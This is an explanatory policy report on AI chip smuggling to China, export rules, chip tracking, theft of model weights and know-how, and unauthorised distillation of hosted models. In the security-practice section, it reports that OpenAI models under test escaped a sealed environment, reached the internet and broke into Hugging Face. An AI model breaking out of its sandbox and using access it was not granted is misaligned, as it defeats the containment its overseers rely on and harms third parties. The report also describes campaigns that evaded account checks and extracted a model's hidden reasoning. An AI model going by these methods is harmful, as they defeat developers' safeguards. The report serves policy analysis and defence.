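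These figures combine two models. One starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave legitimate trade. Epoch AI added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this to allow for accusations that are false or overstated and for chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed. In simplified form:

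smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that holds up / detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a note in the same report gives 10 to 60). The diversion model's estimate of the total is 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate accounts for nearly all of that width. The medians imply that about 47 per cent of allegations hold up, since 282,000 × 0.47 / 0.25 is roughly 530,000. With that share held fixed, a detection rate of 80 per cent gives a total of about 166,000, and a rate of 10 per cent gives 1.3 million, which is close to the whole interval. There is hardly any direct evidence for the detection rate, so Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion, where about 25 per cent is detected, and corporate fraud, where about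 33 per cent is. It considers these crimes more similar to chip smuggling than drug smuggling is, because they too involve financial fraud. It also assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

The data also don't fit a single detection rate well. Two cases, Supermicro and a Singapore company called Megaspeed, make up 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. If large schemes are easier to detect than small ones, most of the smuggled volume may already have been detected, and the true total would be nearer the bottom of the interval. But one more undiscovered scheme the size of Supermicro's would add 141,000. Nobody has charged Megaspeed with anything, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of its missing chips went to China.

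The other model estimates resale inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, based on journalists' reports, and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumes each dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, except during the months when the US government blocked the H20. It then raises the total to account for the smuggled chips that bypass these dealers, which it assumes are about 18 per cent of the total. This gives a median of 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

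Epoch AI averages the results of the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. The final interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either model's because a high guess in one tends to offset a low guess in the other. But errors cancel this way only if the models are independent, and these two share several cases, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates for 2024 are close, at 136,000 and 169,000 chips (the CNAS figure comes from its published code). Epoch AI borrowed its dealer model from CNAS, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The estimates differ more on computing capacity, at 103,000 and 159,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s.

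C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, counted documented transactions instead of modelling the total. According to Chinese procurement records, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities and institutes paid, those shipments would contain about 440 chips, or about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the problem, and they are best read as proof that the routes exist.

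Nvidia said in October 2026 that known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But Epoch AI's total for publicly alleged diversion alone equals about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. Nvidia's description could be accurate only if the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations are largely unfounded.

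### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out AI computing. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces the company to 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore. Megaspeed soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. Bloomberg found from trade records that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

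The gap of 50,000 chips is the main public evidence of diversion, but it is circumstantial. The chips could have gone to China, but some could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI believes most of them were from Nvidia's newest generation at the time, which would make them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Raj's *Explained* says the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. The government added Megaspeed to its Entity List of restricted buyers only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's sales stopped. Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties* says nothing had been added to the list since October 2025. Reuters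 had reported in June that the administration was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

The November listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which calls the listing a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Because Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed, the listing does more to block other suppliers, spare parts and software updates than new Nvidia chips. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* adds that Malaysia will tell its data centres not to host or serve the seven. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, and Singapore has its own inquiry. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

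US officials also allege that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former senior executive and controlling shareholder, worked with China's Ministry of State Security to gather intelligence on Nvidia through its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). The New York Times first reported the allegation, which comes from US intelligence. RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) notes that Reuters could not independently verify it, and no court has ruled on it. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation unfounded and an attempt to smear Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Alice Huang has not commented publicly. Trump has said the attorney general confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia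 chip diversion to China*. The espionage claim is separate from the question of where the chips went.

### Renting chips abroad

Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without importing any hardware. Epoch AI leaves these rentals out of its smuggling estimate because they were generally legal. Reuters reports that rental capacity grew quickly in places like Singapore after the US government decided in May 2025 not to enforce its worldwide licence requirement.

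Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country if it knows they are going to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. TPP is the American measure of chip speed. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or 200 of Nvidia's B300s, at 60,000 TPP each.

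BIS tried to make the threshold hard to avoid, according to Holland & Knight. Separate sites count as one if a network lets them operate as a single pool. The rule also covers computing that a non-Chinese company uses to train models for a Chinese one. The exporter has to find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese owners control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, are exempt if the computing serves no other purpose and someone files a report.

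BIS also says an older rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing. It says companies that read the rule more narrowly and broke it should report themselves. If courts accept this reading, some rentals that the industry treated as legal before November 2026 used chips that should not have been exported without a licence.

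To stop physical smuggling, the same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American-linked or preapproved companies. Officials can then examine a buyer before the chips leave, instead of trying to reconstruct the sale years later. But smugglers could use other countries, such as India, which is not among the six and which some of the shipments found by C4ADS passed through. The requirement also means delays and paperwork for legitimate data centres in Southeast Asia, and more applications for BIS to process.

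### Inspectors and checks on end users

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, confirmed that chips were being smuggled. BIS has had few people to stop it. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* quotes a member of Congress as saying that BIS had "only 11 export control officers conducting end-use checks overseas". CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit on three reported cases, compared with the $55 million a year BIS had for export enforcement.

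Gerut reports that Congress approved an extra $44 million for BIS and that the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, up from total funding of about $191 million in 2025. CNAS argues that enforcement would largely pay for itself through fines. The argument holds for fines on large, established companies. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the year to May 2026 for illegal exports of semiconductor technology to China, and more than four-fifths came from settlements with two such companies. Applied Materials had shipped chipmaking equipment, and Cadence had transferred chip-design technology. But a front company set up to smuggle servers may have no assets left to seize.

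Peters wants penalties to start at four times the value of the illegal transaction, whereas Applied Materials paid twice the value, $252 million for $126 million worth of equipment. But he also warned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations, which are often the cheapest for the government to discover. CNAS would add rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a financial fraud programme that has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011.

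Court cases will be slow even with more investigators, and while prosecution may deter other smugglers, it doesn't recover the chips. Lui's alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, and prosecutors charged him in the autumn of 2026. By then the buyers could have been using even the last of the chips for more than a year and a half.

Inspections can happen sooner, but people can stage them. The Supermicro indictment alleges that Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 for a Commerce Department officer's visit, after the real ones had gone to China. Nvidia's own staff had to inspect another order, worth $120 million, to make sure the equipment worked properly. A broker was arranging that order for a Chinese appliance company, and Epoch AI lists the 2,400 chips in it among the alleged diversions. Even an honest inspection shows only where the servers are that day. CNAS therefore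 recommends that exporters notify BIS whenever controlled chips change hands, which would give inspectors a record to check the servers against.

### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to locate advanced chips. As drafted, it lets them do this through data centre inspections, sworn statements by companies, or a signal from the chip itself, often called a ping.

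One way to verify a ping is to time how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip can't be more than 100 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the answer but couldn't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one building in a city from another. According to Infobae, the same group found pings to be the cheapest of the three options.

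In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

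Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster, at least for software; tracking built into the hardware is much less developed. Since May 2026 all Nvidia's customers have been able to use Fleet Intelligence, a program that runs on their servers and reports on their chips to a service run by Nvidia. On 30 November the company said it would require foreign neoclouds (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) to use the program to prove where their chips are during BIS audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also promised physical inspections but gave no starting date and named no penalties for customers who refuse.

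The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that on the two newest generations it can use cryptography to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. It can't do this on the H100 generation, so an auditor has to place more trust in the owner. A smuggler can also keep the chips off the system. CNAS proposes requiring owners outside the United States to prove regularly that their chips aren't in China before they can import more, so a chip that stopped reporting would count against its owner. This would give real businesses a strong reason to cooperate but would have little effect on a shell company that never intends to place a second order.

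In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Location tracking can't prevent this use, because a chip in Malaysia reports the same position no matter who is renting it.

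The Chip Security Act also would not let anyone switch off a chip that turns up in China. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. This requirement would reduce the value of a stolen or diverted chip much more than tracking would. It would also give hackers a new target, and a fault in the licensing system could shut down data centres whose owners had done nothing wrong.

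## Can trained models and research secrets be stolen?

A smuggler who wants computing power has to get heavy servers past customs, then house and power them. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, even though producing it took a very expensive training run. The final training of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, but the model's 671 billion weights, at one byte each, would pass through a one-gigabit office connection in about an hour and a half.

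DeepSeek gave those weights away, but the leading American developers keep theirs secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who steals a model's weights gets a working model without doing any research.

### Slowing the file down

The large size of the weights file helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (a million megabytes). Ryan Greenblatt, of the California research group Redwood Research, noted in a 2024 essay that most other secrets, such as emails or source code, are much smaller. A developer can therefore slow a theft of weights by capping how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. At one gigabit per second, copying out a terabyte takes a little over two hours. At one megabyte per second it takes nearly 12 days, and at a tenth of that almost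 four months. The cap gives the security team time to notice an unexplained flow of data and shut it off, though it doesn't stop the theft by itself.

The cap on outgoing data can be very low because a language model normally outputs text, which takes up little space. If a server produces 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, at roughly four bytes per token, it sends out 40 kilobytes a second and would need 289 days to send a terabyte. But 1,000 such servers send that much in seven hours, so a limit on the whole data centre would achieve little. The developer has to limit each machine separately and watch for traffic that isn't answers to users.

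A cap on network traffic also can't stop someone from walking out with a disk, and it doesn't protect a copy held by another company that has no cap. Large thefts do happen. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that hackers allegedly took about four terabytes from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. That is about four times the size of the trillion-weight model.

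### What has leaked so far

Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models in about a week. It announced them on 24 February 2023 and let approved researchers download the weights for non-commercial work. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and soon anyone could download them. Meta had already sent the files to outsiders, so the leak didn't require a break-in at the company. Meta asked websites to take down copies, with little effect. The largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, and within days hobbyists were running a compressed copy of the smallest on laptops.

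The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had posted a compressed copy of the unpublished weights of one of its older models. The model was not among the world's best.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023 and stolen details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and took no weights. Executives told employees in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and no customer data was involved.

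The best-documented theft was by an employee, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied files to a personal cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the number of files was more than 500 in the original indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware between them and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. This is part of the technology needed to make a trained model, but Ding did not take a model itself.

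About a month after the first upload, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company, and prosecutors said he had an intern use his identity card so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China.

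A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, which those counts required. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, with a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

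Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" at sentencing. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The second description should worry Google more because, if it is fair, a disorganised amateur copied secrets for almost a year. A cap on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him, since prosecutors showed the jury evidence of more than 2,000 pages, which as plain text would be about six megabytes, or less than a hundred-thousandth of a terabyte.

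In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had given access only to a limited group of organisations. Bloomberg reported that members of a private chat group had been using it since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had login details. According to Tom's Hardware, the group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's names for earlier models, which it had learned from the Mercor breach. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that its own systems were affected, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*. The group's members appear to have used Mythos for simple tasks such as building websites. They never had the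 weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access, which Meta could not do to anyone who had downloaded LLaMA.

### No confirmed theft of a leading model

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may never notice that its model has been copied. If it does notice, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stayed secret for more than a year. An intelligence service that stole a model would probably run it privately and would not announce the theft.

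The lack of public reports that a leading model has been stolen is only weak evidence that none has been. Suppose, for illustration, that you think there is a 30 per cent chance that someone has stolen one, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would have learned of such a theft. After hearing of none, you should lower your estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26 per cent. The lack of reports would be much stronger evidence if thieves usually sold or published what they took, as whoever leaked LLaMA did.

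### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard for protecting weights. It identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. The attacks fall into nine groups, four of which concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are recruiting or coercing staff, intercepting data, gaining physical entry, compromising suppliers, and attacks specific to AI systems.

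The framework sorts attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation and matches each class with a security level that would probably stop those attackers.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
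| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months (insiders have fewer resources but better access) | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

A developer has to close every route that an attacker at the chosen level could use, since any one of them may be enough. The fourth row is the most worrying for a company. Nevo and colleagues thought the most capable states could mount over 100 such operations a year. OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4, a model from 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, ten times the budget in that row. For a government that only wants to use a model, stealing one could be far cheaper than training one.

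The levels are expert estimates, and nobody can easily test the upper ones, because a company can hire ten specialists to attack it for a few months but not a foreign intelligence service with decades of accumulated access. A developer that meets the benchmark for level 4 has followed the best available advice on stopping a state agency, but hasn't proved that it would stop one.

### Where do developers stand?

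Most public information about developers' security comes from the developers. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections for its new model, with more than 100 security measures, including early limits on outgoing data. The measures were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. Shortly before the announcement, the company had also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it aimed to stop. By that description, Anthropic was aiming slightly below RAND's level 3, which covers attacks by senior researchers who turn against their employer.

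Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to recommend security level 2 for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These were recommendations for future models and did not describe the security the company had in place. Google DeepMind added that one developer's security is much less effective if others don't match it, because a thief can steal a comparable model from the company with the weakest security.

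Outside assessments are cautious. Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of weight security as "medium", meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND, say only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lowest levels. SecurityWeek reports a harsher judgement from the 2024 RAND study, that current methods probably can't secure future models that need to interact with the internet, a category that includes any hosted model.

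An accident in July 2026 gave outsiders better evidence about security than the published plans. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models in an environment it meant to be sealed. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* reports that the models found a flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deirdre Mulligan, who studies security at Berkeley, told Conger that OpenAI had apparently not built an adequate enclosure. The reports describe no loss of weights, and a test environment may be less protected than where a company keeps its best model. Still, one of the richest developers failed to block outgoing connections, even though the experiment was designed around blocking them.

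### Stolen know-how lasts longer

Model weights lose value quickly. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, a stolen model will soon be little better than one that anyone can download for free. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. A thief could still do a lot of damage with a powerful hacking model in a few months, but anyone who relies on stolen weights to stay near the frontier has to keep stealing newer models.

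A stolen research method can improve every model the thief trains, though it doesn't provide a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that helped turn raw text predictors into useful assistants and would have been valuable to steal before it was published. If methods improve threefold a year, as is commonly estimated, a secret that halves the compute needed for training is equivalent to about seven and a half months of progress (log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 years). The advantage lasts until competitors discover the method or replace it with a better one, which can take weeks to years.

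Only someone with enough chips and engineers can use a stolen method, though. Ding's start-up would have needed thousands of export-controlled chips to copy Google's platform. Chip controls therefore protect some research secrets indirectly. They protect model weights much less, because running a model takes so few chips. A thief who can't use a secret can still sell it to someone who can.

Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. Developers can keep weights on a few well-protected machines, but some of the most valuable methods are short enough to explain in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore add six routes to the earlier 38, including screens that others can see, former employees and people who coax secrets out of researchers. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human sources, especially employees who accidentally reveal too much at a conference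 or a party. Stolen weights can also reveal some methods, since a skilled engineer can learn from them how the developer designed the model.

Much know-how moves legally, when employees change jobs. California, where most leading American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. An engineer who leaves may not take files or reveal trade secrets but may use general skill and experience, and courts struggle to separate what is secret from what is general skill. When Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers through ordinary recruitment in 2025, OpenAI's research chief told staff, in a memo that Wired published, that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Such mobility helped build Silicon Valley, but it can also spread sensitive knowledge, as it did when A. Q. Khan returned to Pakistan with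 knowledge of uranium enrichment.

### What tighter security costs

The lower RAND levels mostly require things any careful company should do, such as keeping software up to date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to constrain a company noticeably, because it has to classify its information, separate its networks and watch for disloyal employees. Protecting know-how at levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings, government-style background checks and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company may need the government's help with some of this, and some of the preparation could take years.

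The main way to protect know-how is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what their job requires. This limits what any one spy can take, but researchers may also repeat a colleague's failed experiment because they never heard about it. Scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work fairly freely across divisions, which sped up work on the bomb but also gave the spy Klaus Fuchs more to pass on. Compartmentalisation is harder for AI developers because their own coding assistants may have access to everything and can reveal one team's secrets to another. Protecting weights hinders research less, because most researchers can use a model without being able to copy it.

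Nobody has measured how much strict security slows AI research. OpenAI said after the Hugging Face break-in that it was adding controls "at the cost of research velocity", but it gave no figure. If the slowdown were 20 per cent, a developer would lose 4.8 months of progress over two years. That loss would be worthwhile if leaks would otherwise have brought rivals more than 4.8 months closer, but not if the rivals were going to find the same methods anyway. Strict security looks more worthwhile for weights, where a few measures protect one valuable file, than for a typical research idea, which may be public within a year.

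Secrecy also causes problems outside the company. Academics can't check or build on unpublished methods, and outside testers may find fewer dangers in a model they can't examine directly. Background checks based on nationality would exclude many of the researchers who make American developers strong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately take no position on which methods companies should keep secret, and they note that a technique for improving medical reasoning is very different from one that makes weapons easier to build.

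A model could be made to run only on particular hardware, so that a thief with the file alone could not easily use it. Barnett and colleagues list this as a measure that could limit the damage after a theft, but they give it their lowest grade for readiness.

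## Can a hosted model be kept to approved users?

A person can get answers from a hosted model by opening an account, while stealing the model's weights requires breaking into the developer's network or recruiting someone who works there. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it has to work out who its users are from the information it receives over the internet.

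### What a developer can check

The developer can check a user's account details, payment, apparent location and use of the model. An email address is free, and the name on an account may belong to somebody else. A payment card identifies the bank that issued it but not the holder's citizenship, and a Chinese student in Boston may well pay with an American card. The network address may belong to a relay in a third country instead of the user's own connection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes barred users who combined disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and relays through household internet connections, so that their account details, payment and location all looked like those of ordinary customers.

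The developer learns even less about individuals from a business account. One contract may cover thousands of employees of many nationalities. If the customer builds the model into its own product, the questions come from people who have no dealings with the developer.

A developer could ask users for passports. This would stop casual evaders, but a person with a valid passport can log in and let someone else use the model. Some rules depend on facts that a passport doesn't show. For example, the US deemed-export rule exempts a French citizen who has American permanent residence, but a French passport doesn't record that status. Checking documents also wouldn't reveal what a user plans to do with the model.

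Behaviour is better evidence of purpose, though a single request rarely reveals much. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many honest users might type that. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, but by then the users already have many of the answers they wanted.

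### The distillation campaigns

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could also reach.

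The companies gained access through commercial resellers that keep large stocks of false accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic holds the logs, so outsiders largely have to trust these claims.

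Other American developers made similar complaints. TechInformed reports Anthropic's claims alongside an OpenAI memo of 12 February. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used other companies' routing services to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Lawfare notes that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

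Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions in February. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Moonshot has since told Chinese media that architectural changes, not distillation, improved its Kimi K3 model.

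Bans and better detection did not end the campaigns. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts by seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July. At that rate, it would have passed its February total in just over four hours. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

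Some of the growth may reflect better counting, since Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba after June. That month it told two senators that Alibaba's campaign came to 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. The September figure is five times as high, but it covers later months.

Some people used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as those of its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It spread the requests over 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, so a limit on requests per account would not have caught them. One of the customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to have had ties to the Chinese military,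 was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements and didn't know that an American company was receiving it. A check on the account holder could not have identified this user.

Nearly all these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused and campaigns for tighter export controls. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, provides some independent evidence from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. The documents describe Chinese researchers using American models to write training material, companies developing software to automate the process, and officials encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. They are good evidence that the practice is common in China, but they don't confirm the fake accounts or Anthropic's counts.

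### What a distilled model gets

The distiller sees the teacher model's answers but not its weights, so what the new model learns depends on those answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable, but developers often hide that reasoning or show only a summary. Several of the campaigns tried to extract it anyway. One lab tested more than 12,000 ways of asking for it and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which gave it the scores it needed to train its own model by trial and error.

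Distillation can improve a model on subjects the questions didn't cover, because better reasoning helps with almost any task. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either. Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the distilled model.

Distillation is much less useful for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model acquires its basic abilities. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion, or about 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, thinks distillers can't reproduce the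 full capabilities of American models and instead make similar ones to sell for less.

After pretraining, though, a small amount of data can improve a model a lot. Training one smaller model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 improved its mathematics more than DeepSeek's extensive trial-and-error training did. By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were more than enough, and even the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek could have been useful.

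### How much of China's progress does it explain?

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency published an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They added that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained this way. None of the companies responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

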